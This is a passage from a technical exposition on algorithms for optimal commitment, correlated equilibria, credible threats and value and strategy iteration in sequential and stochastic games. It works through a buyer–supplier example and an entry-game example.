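A leader who accepts a slightly worse payoff can avoid the hardness when the game is in tree form. Bošanský and colleagues round the leader's payoffs to multiples of a small unit and work back from the end. For each state, they make a table with the most that the leader can offer the follower while still getting at least a given amount. In the buyer's game, with a unit of 1, the table for state B includes these entries:

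| Buyer gets at least | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most the supplier can get | 6 | 4½ | 3 | 1½ | 0 |

At A, the punishment value of cheating is 3, so the algorithm deletes the entries for 9 and 10. The largest that remains is 8, which is the exact answer here.

The algorithm rounds the leader's payoffs but keeps the follower's exact. A small rounding error in the leader's payoff loses the leader only a little, but if the algorithm overstated the follower's payoff by any amount, the follower might disobey and the leader could lose everything. Rounding lowers the leader's payoff by at most one rounding unit for each level of the tree, so to get within ε of the best payoff, the algorithm needs a unit of about ε divided by the tree's height. Its running time therefore grows in proportion to 1/ε³.

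### A leader who creates chance

Banning chance moves from the rules doesn't always help, because the leader's own lotteries can take their place. Letchford and Conitzer give a chain of moves in which this happens. With three outcomes it works like this:

- The follower stops, with payoffs (0, 2/3), or goes on.
- The leader stops, with payoffs (1/3, 1), or goes on.
- The follower stops, with payoffs (0, 1/2), or goes on.
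- The leader chooses between (2/9, 1) and (1, 0).

The leader would like to reach (1, 0), but that ending gives the follower nothing. The follower's punishment values are 2/3 at the first move and 1/2 at the third, which are the follower's payoffs from stopping there. To keep the follower going at the third move, the leader has to choose (2/9, 1) at least half the time. If the leader chooses it exactly half the time, the leader also has to stop at the second move with probability at least 1/3 to keep the follower going at the first. The leader does best with these minimum probabilities, so each of the leader's three endings occurs a third of the time.

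Letchford and Conitzer replace the chance move in their proofs with such a chain to show that the problem is NP-hard even without chance moves, either with three players or with two players if the game is in graph form. In the graph-form result, the leader must use the same lottery at a state regardless of how play reached it.

### Counting corners

With advice, two-player games in tree form are easy to solve even with chance moves. Bošanský and colleagues work backward and store, for each state, the set of payoff pairs that the leader can bring about. At a leader's state they take all mixtures of pairs from the next states' sets. At a follower's state they first remove the pairs that give the follower less than it could get by choosing another action and facing the harshest punishment, then do the same. At a chance move they average the sets. The follower's lowest payoff in each set is the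 punishment value, so the algorithm doesn't need a separate pass to find it.

The sets stay small because combining or averaging two of them gives at most as many corners as the two had together. The set for a state therefore has at most one corner per ending below it in the tree. An algorithm by Jiří Čermák and colleagues (2016), which Zhang and colleagues cite, also covers games with hidden information, but only those without chance moves.

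This bound does not hold in graph form, where several earlier states can lead to the same later state. Each earlier state may use all the corners of the later state's set, so the later state's endings count once for every route to it. The bound is then the number of endings in the tree form, which can be exponentially larger. The algorithm described in the previous section therefore looks only for the corners it needs.

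The table lists the main results for two players who take turns. S is the number of states where a player moves, and Z is the number of endings.

| Form | Chance moves | What the leader can do | Time for an exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| graph | no | fix one action at each state | about S(S + Z) |
| tree | no | use lotteries | about S × Z² |
| tree | no | use lotteries and advice | about S × Z |
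| tree | yes | use lotteries | NP-hard |
| tree | yes | use lotteries and advice | about S × Z |
| graph | no | use lotteries but not memory | NP-hard |
| graph | yes | use lotteries, memory and advice | polynomial |

Bošanský and colleagues also claimed that, in graph-form games, the problem is NP-hard for a leader who can give advice but has no memory. They withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof and left the question open. The last row of the table allows memory, so it doesn't answer this question.

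Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, deal with the corners by approximating the sets. Their games allow simultaneous moves and may revisit the same state, with later rewards discounted. They describe each state's set by a fixed list of flat sides, which can move inwards but cannot turn, so the description never gets longer. The algorithm repeatedly shrinks the sets by removing payoffs that would require someone to obey against their own interest. To find these, it compares the payoff from obeying with the reward from a different action plus the value of the threat that follows. The method, QPACE, was originally for games in which nobody can commit, and Letchford and colleagues adapt it by dropping the comparisons for the leader, who has promised to obey.

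They also show how much advice can help the leader. In a slightly simplified version of one of their games, the follower can leave at once with ½ or go on to a state where both players choose at the same time. In that state, the leader and follower get (1, 0.01) if they coordinate on one pair of actions, (0.01, 1) if they coordinate on another, and nothing otherwise. A leader who can give advice tosses a fair coin to choose the pair and tells the follower which action to play. Each player then expects 0.505, so the follower goes on. Without advice, the follower goes on only if the leader plays its action from the follower's preferred pair at least half the time. The follower then always plays for that pair, and the leader gets at most 0.01 there.

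### A follower who can only leave

Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2022), in *Planning with Participation Constraints*, study a follower whose only way to disobey is to quit. Their main example is a ride-hailing company that assigns every trip to a driver, who can sign off at any time. The driver's onward utility must be at least 0 at every point, so the company can assign a trip that loses the driver money only if it makes up for the loss later.

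The punishment value here is 0 at every state, so we don't need to solve the zero-sum game. The driver can always secure 0 by signing off, and the company can hold the driver to 0 because the model also lets it end the work at any state.

This saves little time, since the backward pass was the cheap part of the computation anyway. The company still has to decide how to compensate the driver. Suppose it wants to assign a trip to a remote suburb, which is worth 10 to the company and −4 to the driver. Afterwards the evening is equally likely to be busy or quiet, and the company assigns one more trip:

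| Evening | Ordinary trip (company, driver) | Good trip (company, driver) |
|---|---|---|
| busy | (5, 0) | (1, 8) |
| quiet | (4, 0) | (2, 8) |

The driver needs 4 on average after the first trip. A good trip costs the company 4 on a busy evening but only 2 on a quiet one. The company should therefore promise the driver a good trip whenever the evening is quiet, which brings it 10 + ½ × 5 + ½ × 2 = 13.5. Promising one on busy evenings instead would satisfy the driver equally well but bring the company only 12.5.

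The algorithm in *Planning with Participation Constraints* builds each trade-off curve this way, always raising the driver's payoff where doing so lowers the company's payoff least. It then cuts off the part where the driver gets less than 0. The algorithm stores every corner of the curves, so it can take exponential time, but it takes polynomial time if the number of steps is fixed. Zhang and colleagues also give a rounded version that gets within ε of the best payoff in polynomial time and never breaks the driver's constraint. Their second 2022 paper on the problem gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm that evaluates the curves in chosen directions instead of storing them.

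The same model covers an employer who gives candidates a series of tests. More tests make it easier to tell good candidates from bad ones, but a candidate will drop out if the burden of the remaining tests outweighs what they expect to gain from passing. The exact algorithm finds the best policy with at most N tests in time polynomial in N.

### Learning the curves

Some games are too large for a program to visit every state. Programs for chess and similar games handle this by training a neural network to estimate a position's value from its features. Ling and colleagues do the same for commitment problems, except that their network estimates a whole trade-off curve for each state.

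In the game described earlier, the follower exits or stays, and if they stay, the leader chooses between (10, −1) and (−1, 1). Suppose that exiting gives the leader −2 and the follower some amount k between −1 and 1. The leader then has to promise the follower an expected payoff of k for staying and gets (9 − 11k)/2, which is 4.5 if k is 0 and 1.75 if k is ½. A summary of the leader's state that works for every k must therefore contain the whole line between the two endings. The punishment value of the same state is a single number, −1, whatever k is.

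To train the network, Ling and colleagues sample states by playing through the game. For each sampled state, the network estimates the curve of that state and the curves of the states that can follow it. They combine the later curves into a target for the current one, using the exact method for game trees described above, and adjust the network to bring its estimate closer to the target.

The punishment values thus determine where to cut each curve, and a mistake in the curve can lead the leader to make a promise it cannot keep. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, the follower can get slightly less than 1 at a certain state, but the network estimates exactly 1. The same could happen to the buyer. If the network estimated that payment gives the supplier 6.2 instead of 6, the buyer would promise the supplier 3 by paying with probability 3/6.2, or about 0.484. The supplier would actually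 get only 2.90, so it would cheat. The buyer would then sue, as threatened, and get 0 instead of 8, because either the suit fails or the supplier fights it.

Backward induction can also give an upper limit on the payoff the leader can promise the follower. Here both players try to raise the follower's payoff, so the recursion takes a maximum at every state. In the buyer's game, the limit at state B is 6, so an estimate of 6.2 must be too high.

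Ling and colleagues' method guarantees that the follower has no reason to disobey the final plan, and they bound how much the leader can lose because of errors in the learned curves. In their experiments, the method found approximate solutions to games too large to search completely. It also worked when the payoffs varied between games, because the network could apply what it learned about one state to similar ones.

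## When neither player can commit

The plans in the last three sections rely on a leader who keeps every promise and carries out every threat. Without such a leader, a mediator has to advise both players. The plan must then be an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), meaning neither player gains by disobeying it. Either player may now break the plan, so there are two punishments to compute.

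### Two zero-sum games

The supplier's punishment is the one computed earlier. The buyer's is computed by running the same backward pass on the buyer's rewards, with the roles reversed.

| State | Acting player | Worth of each action to the buyer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | supplier | settle: 1; fight: 0 | 0 |
| C | buyer | carry on: 3; sue: 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 | 3 |
| B | buyer | keep: 10; pay: 6 | 10 |
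| A | supplier | deliver: 10; cheat: 3 | 3 |

Each state then has one floor, the punishment value of the player who acts there. The supplier must expect at least 3 at A and 2 at D, as before, and the buyer must expect at least 10 at B and 3 at C.

Paying gives the buyer 6, which is below the buyer's floor of 10. The mediator can never recommend it, even with a small probability, because the floor applies after each recommendation separately. The buyer therefore keeps any goods that arrive, so delivering gives the supplier 0, which is below the supplier's floor of 3, and the mediator has to recommend cheating. At C, suing brings the buyer nothing because the supplier will fight, so the buyer carries on. The only equilibrium outcome is (3, 5), the same as without a mediator. Commitment raises the buyer's payoff by 5, from 3 to 8, and lowers the supplier's by 2.

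The mediator can't help here because the game ends when the buyer keeps the goods, so the supplier has no chance to respond. Suppose instead that an unpaid supplier can publish a complaint, which lowers the buyer's payoff by 5 and the supplier's by 1. A buyer who is punished for keeping the goods then gets only 10 − 5 = 5, so the floor at B drops to 6. The mediator can now recommend that the buyer pay half the time and keep the goods otherwise, and that the supplier not complain when the buyer keeps them on the mediator's advice. The supplier's expected payoff is 3, so it delivers, and the buyer's expected payoff is 8 without any commitment.

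### Floors with a small tolerance

Zhang and colleagues compute the best EFCE only approximately, so they need a definition that allows for small errors. A player is ε-best responding if, at every point on the path and after every recommendation,

(onward utility from obeying) ≥ (onward utility from the best way of disobeying) − ε.

In an ε-EFCE both players are ε-best responding, so neither can gain more than ε by disobeying. The formula displayed in the paper mistakenly adds ε to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it. This would require obeying to be better than disobeying by at least ε, so a larger tolerance would make the condition harder to meet. The condition is correct in the sentence that introduces the definition and in the later lemmas.

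Theorem 4 in the paper reduces the problem to planning with floors, as Theorem 1 did for a leader and a follower. For any ε ≥ 0 and any numbers x and y, some plan under which both players are ε-best responding gives them at least x and y if and only if some plan gives them at least x and y and also satisfies

(the acting player's onward utility) ≥ uᵖ(s) − ε

at every state s on the path, after every on-path history and every recommendation. Off the path, both players switch to the recorded choices from the zero-sum game against whoever deviated first. The proof again rests on the fact that the harshest threats never break a plan that the players would otherwise obey.

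There is no leader whose payoff the plan should maximise, so the user chooses a weight for each player's payoff. The algorithm then looks for the plan with the largest weighted sum of payoffs.

### Why the exact method breaks down

The exact algorithm for a leader and a follower works because the corners of a trade-off curve are never too close together. How close they can be depends on how many digits their coordinates need.

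Suppose player 1's payoffs on a curve need a digits and player 2's need b digits. A floor for player 2 cuts the curve at a point between two corners. Computing player 1's payoff there requires dividing by the difference between player 2's payoffs at the two corners, so the result can need about a + b digits. Likewise, a floor for player 1 can make player 2's payoff need about a + b digits.

If only the follower has floors, b stays short and a grows by about b with each cut. If the floors alternate between the players, each new length is the sum of the last two, as in the Fibonacci sequence. If both lengths start at one unit, 40 cuts can produce numbers about 41 units long in the one-sided case and 267,914,296 units long in the alternating case, not counting the digits that ordinary rewards and probabilities add at each step. The corners can therefore be doubly exponentially close together,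 as Zhang and colleagues point out, and a binary search would need exponentially many steps to separate them.

Their algorithm for EFCE stops early instead. It works back through the states, as before, and makes three changes:

- It applies a floor at every state, not only at the follower's.
- It stops each binary search when the two directions differ by less than ε/(10n²), where n is the number of states.
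- It lowers the floor at state s by (n − s − 1)/n × ε, so that small errors in the later curves don't make it reject a plan that is actually acceptable.

Each step back adds an error of at most ε/n, so the total stays below ε. For five states and ε = 0.001, a search takes 19 halvings, compared with 205 for the exact search in the buyer's game. Making the answer ten times more accurate adds three or four halvings to each search, which is why the running time is polynomial in n, log(1/ε) and the number of actions. This running time counts each arithmetic operation as one step.

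Theorem 5 guarantees that the result is at most ε worse than the best exact EFCE and that some ε-EFCE achieves it. The result may also be much better, because a small tolerance can let in plans that the exact condition rules out. Suppose that keeping the goods is worth 6.001 to the buyer, who can't be punished for it. The only exact equilibrium outcome is still (3, 5), because paying falls short of the floor by 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, delivery and payment become acceptable, and the buyer's payoff doubles to 6. Anyone using the algorithm therefore has to decide whether players would overlook a gain of that size.

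The printed algorithm also needs a repair. When a point lies below a floor, the algorithm replaces it with a stored point, the one on the curve that meets the floor and is best for the overall objective. With a leader and a follower, this is always the point where the floor cuts the curve, but with two sets of floors it may not be. Suppose the objective is player 1's payoff, a curve at one of player 1's states runs from (8, 8) to (12, 4), and player 1's floor there is 10. If player 2 acts just before and can get 5 by stopping, the algorithm first finds player 2's best point on the curve, (8, 8), which is below player 1's floor. The correct replacement is (10, 6), but the printed rule uses (12, 4). Player 2 then appears to get at most 4 by going on, so the algorithm rejects the move, even though (11, 5) would meet player 1's floor and give player 2 as much as stopping.

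The algorithm can solve the problem by storing the point where the floor cuts the curve, whatever the objective, and its running time stays polynomial. Its last line should also return the weighted sum instead of player 1's payoff.

*Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2020) gives an exact algorithm for games written as trees in which both players see every chance move. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the tree, but for a game like Nim the tree is exponentially larger than the list of states.

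### Threats that nobody would carry out

In the version of the buyer's game with complaints, the supplier delivers and the buyer sometimes pays because each fears the other's response. But suing costs the buyer 3, complaining costs the supplier 1, and neither player has committed to carrying out the threat.

The standard example of this problem is the entry game, and the payoffs here are from UC Davis lecture notes. A firm considers entering a market that a chain store already controls. If it stays out, the incumbent gets 5 and the entrant gets 1. If it enters, the incumbent either fights, and both get 0, or accommodates, and both get 2.

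In the zero-sum game against the entrant, the incumbent fights. Entering is then worth 0 to the entrant and staying out is worth 1, so the entrant's floor is 1. Staying out meets this floor, and "stay out, and fight if the entrant comes in" is an EFCE with payoffs of 5 for the incumbent and 1 for the entrant. The incumbent's floor after entry is 2, which would rule out fighting if entry were on the path of play, but here the entrant stays out. Entry followed by accommodation is also an EFCE.

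The first equilibrium depends on a wrong prediction, even though neither player acts against its own interest in it. The entrant stays out because it expects the incumbent to fight, which would make entering a loss, and so the incumbent never has to fight. But once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets 0 by fighting and 2 by accommodating, so an incumbent that cares only about these payoffs will accommodate. An entrant who sees this will enter.

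Reinhard Selten proposed subgame perfection in 1965 to rule out such threats, and in the entry game only entry followed by accommodation satisfies it. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1988, first published in 1978) considers a chain that faces 20 such entrants in different towns, one after another. By backward induction the chain accommodates all 20. It has no reason to fight the last entrant, so fighting the nineteenth can't influence what the last one expects, and the same argument works back to the first. The result is a paradox because it seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few to frighten off the rest.

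One way out is to assume that the entrants are slightly unsure about the chain's preferences. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, discuss models in which a player has a small probability of being a type that prefers to fight. An ordinary player can then gain by fighting early on to keep up the impression of being that type. Fudenberg and Maskin also show that by varying the kind of irrationality, however unlikely it is, one can support almost any outcome that gives both players more than their zero-sum values.

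### The worst credible punishment

Gan and Majumdar use the name EFCE for a stricter concept, in which obedience must be worthwhile after every history, including those that begin with a deviation. Their conditions require the payoffs that follow a deviation to be ones that some equilibrium produces from the next state onward.

The punishment value then becomes the worst payoff that the deviator can get in a credible equilibrium. Write wᵢ(s) for the worst such payoff for player i from state s. It can be computed backwards too, but the rule depends on who acts:

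- If player i acts at s, wᵢ(s) is the largest value of rᵢ(s,a) + Σ P(s,a,s′) wᵢ(s′) over the actions a. This is the same rule as in the zero-sum game.
- If the opponent acts at s, wᵢ(s) is the lowest payoff for player i among the actions and credible continuations that the opponent is willing to choose. The opponent is willing if they get at least their own worst credible payoff at s.

In the zero-sum game, the punisher can take any action that hurts the deviator. When neither player can commit, the punisher's own rewards also matter, so the calculation has to track which pairs of payoffs are possible in each state, instead of a single number.

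In the entry game, the incumbent is willing only to accommodate, so the entrant's worst credible payoff after entry is 2 rather than the zero-sum value of 0. The entrant's floor at the start rises from 1 to 2, and staying out no longer meets it. In the buyer's game, the supplier's worst credible payoff at C is 3 instead of 1. Cheating is then worth 5 to the supplier, so the supplier's floor at A rises from 3 to 5.

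In a finite turn-taking game, this requirement rules out almost every threat. If no player is ever indifferent between two actions, there is only one credible equilibrium, and ordinary backward induction finds it. A threat can be credible only where a player is indifferent. If fighting gave the incumbent 2, the same as accommodating, the threat to fight would be credible and could keep the entrant out.

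Finitely repeated games with simultaneous moves leave a little more room for cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin note that if the game being repeated has several equilibria, the players can sometimes support earlier cooperation by threatening to finish with a bad one. Benoît and Krishna's *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998) derives the results for finite and infinite repetition from a single model.

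### Punishments in repeated games

Credible threats are much easier to find when a relationship has no fixed last period. Suppose the same incumbent and entrant play the entry game in every period, forever, and each values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. In one possible plan, the entrant stays out. If it ever enters, the incumbent fights once and the entrant then stays out again. If the incumbent fails to fight, the entrant enters in every later period and the incumbent accommodates.

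An incumbent who fights gets 0 now and 5 in every later period, while one who accommodates gets 2 in every period. The discounted averages per period are 5δ and 2, so fighting is worthwhile if δ is at least 2/5. The threat to fight is then credible, and the entrant's worst credible payoff is 1 per period, the same as its zero-sum value. If δ is below 2/5, no future reward is large enough to make the incumbent fight, and the only credible equilibrium is entry and accommodation in every period.

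The folk theorem is the general version of this result. In a repeated game, each player has a minimax value, which is the least that the others can hold them to in a single period. With two players, this is the value of the zero-sum game against that player. By the theorem, if players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs above these values can arise in an equilibrium. Like an EFCE, the simplest proof uses the harshest threat available. The players follow the plan until someone deviates, then hold the deviator to the minimax value forever. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that this threat may not be credible, because punishing forever may hurt the punisher.

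James Friedman's solution was for players to respond to a deviation by playing an equilibrium of the one-period game forever. Nobody has a reason to depart from that, so the threat is credible, but it may be too mild. In the entry game, the incumbent would accommodate forever, which gives the entrant 2 per period and so doesn't deter entry.

Another approach is to punish anyone who fails to punish. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, used this idea for players who don't discount the future. The opponent holds a deviator to the minimax value just long enough to wipe out the gain from deviating, a punisher who refuses suffers a longer punishment, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin give a game in which this fails for every δ below 1. Each player chooses C or D. The payoffs are 1 each if both choose C and −1 each if both choose D, and if they differ, the player who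 chose C gets 0 and the other gets −2. Choosing D holds the opponent to 0 but gives the punisher −2 per period, so each punishment in the sequence has to be longer than the one before. The punishments can't keep growing under discounting, because periods in the distant future count for almost nothing.

Their solution for two players is for both to punish each other at the same time. For a fixed number of periods after any deviation, each player plays the strategy that minimises the other's best payoff, and then they return to the plan. If anyone deviates during the punishment, it starts again.

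In the example, suppose δ is 0.9 and the plan is to choose C together three-quarters of the time and D together otherwise, for an average of ½. One period of mutual punishment is enough. A player who goes along with it gets an average of 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × ½ = 0.35 per period. A player who chooses C instead gets 0 now and faces the punishment again next period, for an average of 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315. So both players accept the punishment.

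Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that punishments never need to be more complicated than this. He proved that, among credible equilibria in which players don't randomise, each player has a worst one. Any outcome of a credible equilibrium can be supported by threatening each deviator with their own worst equilibrium, regardless of how or when they deviated. He called this collection of threats an optimal penal code. A game with n players needs only n + 1 paths of play, one to follow and one punishment for each player. If a player deviates from their own punishment, it starts again.

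The plan for the repeated entry game has this form, with three paths: staying out, fighting once and then staying out, and entry with accommodation. In Abreu's result, as in the one for a leader who can commit, a single harshest threat for each deviator is enough, but that threat now has to come from the set of equilibria.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, give conditions under which, once players are patient enough (δ is high enough), credible threats support exactly the same payoffs as threats that need not be credible.

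### Computing the threat point

The pair of worst punishments for the two players is often called the threat point or disagreement point. If threats don't have to be credible, it can be computed first. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) turned the folk theorem into an algorithm for two-player games in which the players care about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds. The algorithm solves two zero-sum games, one against each player, to get the threat point, then finds a plan with payoffs above it that the threats can support. Finding an equilibrium of a single round is much harder in general.

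Munoz de Cote and Littman's *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* extends the method to games in which each round is itself a stochastic game. Players may move simultaneously, which can make exact values irrational, so the algorithm solves the two zero-sum games by value iteration to any desired accuracy. Among the payoffs above the threat point, it searches for the one that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over that point. Like the search on trade-off curves, this search repeatedly solves a one-player planning problem with different weights on the two payoffs.

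If the buyer and the supplier repeat their game forever, the two backward passes give the threat point (3, 3). Delivery and payment give each of them 6, and no other plan gives both of them as much. So a buyer who can't commit gets 6 per order in the repeated game, but could get only 3 from a single order.

If threats do have to be credible, the threat point and the set of equilibrium payoffs depend on each other, so an algorithm has to find them together. In the repeated entry game, it can start with the zero-sum value of 1 per period as a guess for the entrant's worst payoff. If δ is 0.3, fighting is worth at most 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to the incumbent and accommodating is worth at least 2, so the incumbent accommodates. An entrant who enters then gets at least 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. Repeating the calculation with each new guess gives 1.91, then 1.973, and the guesses approach 2. If δ is 0.5,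 fighting can be worth 2.5, which is more than 2, so the threat is credible and the first guess of 1 was correct.

*An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring* (Abreu and Sannikov, 2014) computes the set of credible payoffs this way for repeated games in which the players see each other's actions (perfect monitoring). Their 2016 working paper with Benjamin Brooks, *A "Pencil Sharpening" Algorithm for Two Player Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring*, extends the idea to games with changing states. The algorithm keeps one pair of payoffs for each state and moves these pairs clockwise around the edges of the sets of equilibrium payoffs.

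*Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov, 2020) speeds up the calculation by solving directly for the long-run value of the current plan where an incentive constraint is slack, and updating values one step at a time only where a constraint binds. In preliminary simulations, the algorithm was significantly more efficient than existing methods. The results also limit how complicated the set of equilibrium payoffs can be for two players, but with three or more the set may have infinitely many corners.

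## Games that can cycle or never end

The repeated games of the last section go on forever, but each round moves from its first state to its last. Many games have no such order. Suppose every suit in the buyer's game now succeeds, and the supplier can either settle or appeal. An appeal sends the dispute back to the buyer.

| State | Acting player | Action | Reward to the supplier | What comes next |
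|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | buyer | carry on | 3 | end |
| C | buyer | sue | 0 | D |
| D | supplier | settle | 1 | end |
| D | supplier | appeal | 0 | C |

The backward pass needs V(D) to find V(C), and it needs V(C) to find V(D). We can still write down what each value must satisfy:

V(C) = min(3, V(D)) and V(D) = max(1, V(C)).

But any number from 1 to 3 solves these equations, as long as V(C) and V(D) are equal. The true punishment value is 1. The supplier can get 1 by settling, and it can't get more if the buyer always sues, because appealing forever gives it nothing. A buyer who took 3 as the punishment value would put the value of cheating at 5 instead of 3. It would then promise the supplier too much and get 20/3 instead of 8.

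### Discounting

This problem disappears if players discount later rewards, as in the repeated entry game. A reward t moves from now then counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the game ends after each move, which is how Shapley's 1953 games ended.

With γ = 0.9 the equations become

V(C) = min(3, 0.9 × V(D)) and V(D) = max(1, 0.9 × V(C)),

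and the only solution is V(D) = 1 and V(C) = 0.9. The false solution at 3 fails because an appeal now costs the supplier a tenth of whatever it hopes to win.

One can solve a larger game in the same way as the Royal Game of Ur, by starting with any guess for every state and repeatedly applying the rule from the backward pass to all states at once:

new V(s) = the largest or smallest, over actions a, of r₂(s,a) + γ Σ P(s,a,s′) × old V(s′).

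This is value iteration, and it always converges when γ is below 1. Suppose the old guess is wrong by at most e at every state. Averaging over chance moves and taking a maximum or minimum cannot make the error larger than e. Multiplying by γ then leaves an error of at most γe, so the error shrinks toward zero as the rounds repeat. The equations cannot have two different solutions, because a round would bring two such solutions closer together, yet it leaves every solution unchanged.

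If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, no value exceeds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If all estimates start at zero, the error after k rounds is therefore at most 10 × 0.9ᵏ. This bound first falls below 0.01 after 66 rounds. Those 66 rounds are backward induction on a version of the game that stops after 66 moves, and the omitted moves are worth less than 0.01 in total.

The number of rounds grows quickly as players become more patient.

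| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Rounds until the error is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 |

These are worst cases, and the dispute above needs far fewer rounds. From zero, two rounds give the exact answer. From a guess of 3 for both states, the values fall by a tenth in each round until settling becomes the better choice, and the twelfth round gives the exact answer.

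A program can also check its accuracy as it goes. If no value changed by more than c in the last round, the remaining error is at most cγ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, a largest change of 0.001 means every value is within 0.009 of its true value.

The optimal strategies are memoryless, as in the finite game. Once the values are known, each player can choose an action that attains the maximum or minimum at the current state and repeat it whenever play returns there. The argument for threatening the harshest punishment still holds, because it requires only that each player have a strategy that secures V(s) from every state s.

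### From approximate values to exact ones

Value iteration gets ever closer to the answer but may never reach it. One way to finish is to stop when the error is too small to hide a mistake about which action is best. Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms for Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators*, state how small that is for games that are certain to stop. If the game's equations have n unknowns and D is the largest common denominator of the numbers in any one equation, an error of at most

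1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ × Dⁿ)

is enough. Two different values in such a game are always further apart than twice this amount, so the action that looks best really is best. One then fixes these actions and solves ordinary linear equations for the exact values. With five unknowns and fair coins, the required accuracy is 1/2,048.

Strategy iteration gets the exact answer differently, by improving a whole strategy at a time:

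1. Choose any memoryless strategy for the leader.
2. Find the follower's best response to it. Since the leader's moves are now fixed, this is a one-player planning problem, which linear programming solves in polynomial time.
3. At each of the leader's states, check whether some other action would leave the follower with less, given the values just found. Switch to the best such action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the leader has no reason to switch.

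In the discounted dispute, suppose the buyer starts with "carry on". Then V(C) is 3, and the supplier appeals at D because 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 1. Suing would give the supplier 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43, less than 3, so the buyer switches to suing. Against a buyer who always sues, the supplier does best by settling. V(D) is then 1 and V(C) is 0.9, and the buyer has no reason to switch back.

A switch never leaves the leader worse off. If the leader used the new actions for one move and then returned to the old strategy, the follower would get no more than before at any state, and less wherever the leader switched. The same holds if the leader uses the new actions for two moves, three moves, or forever. So no strategy can repeat, and the process stops because there are finitely many strategies. At that point the values satisfy the equations, which have only one solution.

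Only one side should improve its strategy at a time. If both players switch greedily to the best reply against the other's last strategy, the process may cycle, as Chatterjee and colleagues point out, citing earlier work by Anne Condon.

The number of memoryless strategies is exponential in the number of states, so the argument above doesn't show that strategy iteration is fast. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick supplied the missing bound in 2013. For a game with n states and m actions in total, they proved that the number of rounds is at most proportional to

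m/(1 − γ) × log(n/(1 − γ)).

For a fixed discount factor, this makes the algorithm strongly polynomial, meaning the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on how many digits the rewards have. It was the first strongly polynomial algorithm for these games. Yinyu Ye had proved a similar result for the one-player case shortly before.

Chatterjee and colleagues improve the best known bound of this type by a logarithmic factor. Their analysis uses the spectral gap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of the matrix of transition probabilities. When the gap is large, the starting point of a random process soon has little effect on where the process is, and the old guesses in an iteration that uses the same probabilities soon have little effect on its results. The paper also applies the idea to games without discounting, where both methods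 are usually fast in practice but can take exponential time in the worst case.

### Promises based on an inexact punishment value

As earlier examples showed, a buyer who promises slightly too little can end up with nothing. In the original game, promising 3.3 instead of the exact 3 lowers the buyer's payoff only from 8 to 7.8, but if the buyer promises 2.9, the supplier cheats, the buyer sues, and the buyer gets 0.

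When rewards are never negative, value iteration started from zero underestimates the true values and rises toward them, and underestimating is the more harmful kind of error here. A leader who stops after 66 rounds and promises the follower exactly the computed amount will usually promise slightly too little.

One remedy is to add a margin to the estimate. If the estimate is within δ of the true value, adding δ gives a promise that is never too low and at most 2δ too high. For δ = 0.01, this costs the buyer at most 0.0133. Another remedy is to start the iteration from an upper limit, such as 10 when γ is 0.9 and rewards are at most 1. The values then fall towards the true value, so the leader can stop at any round with a number that is not too low.

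However, a good estimate of the value does not by itself give an equally good threat. Suppose every estimate is within ε, and the leader punishes by choosing whichever action looks harshest. Each choice may be slightly wrong, and the losses can add up over an endless game. The most that the follower can get against this strategy may exceed the true value by up to

2γε/(1 − γ),

which is 0.18 when ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. A margin of 0.01 would be too small in that case.

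The leader can avoid guessing at the margin by evaluating the threat itself. Once the leader has chosen a memoryless punishment, finding the follower's best reply is a one-player problem that can be solved exactly. The value of that reply is the most the follower can get by disobeying, so it is the right amount to promise under this threat. The threat may not be quite the harshest, but in the buyer's game each extra 0.01 promised lowers the buyer's payoff by only 0.0067.

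### Games without discounting

Discounting is not always reasonable, because a player may care only about whether something ever happens, such as the supplier winning the case, or about an average over a very long time.

In 1992, Condon studied simple stochastic games, in which one player tries to reach a target state, the other tries to prevent it, and at some states the next move is random. The value of a state is the probability that the first player reaches the target when both play optimally. She also showed that one can assume, without loss of generality, that play is certain to stop.

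The question of whether this probability is at least ½ belongs to both NP, the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are easy to check, and coNP, the problems whose "no" answers do. The proof is a memoryless strategy, for the first player if the answer is yes and for the opponent if it is no. Anyone can check it by computing the other player's best reply, which is a one-player problem.

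Few natural problems without an obvious fast algorithm have this property. If an NP-hard problem were also in coNP, NP and coNP would be the same, which most researchers doubt. The membership was therefore good evidence that simple stochastic games were easier than the leader's NP-hard problems in the earlier sections, but it did not provide a fast algorithm. Linear programming and testing whether a number is prime were once in the same position. Leonid Khachiyan found a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming in 1979, and one for primality testing followed in 2002. Simple stochastic games remained without a known polynomial-time algorithm for more than three decades.

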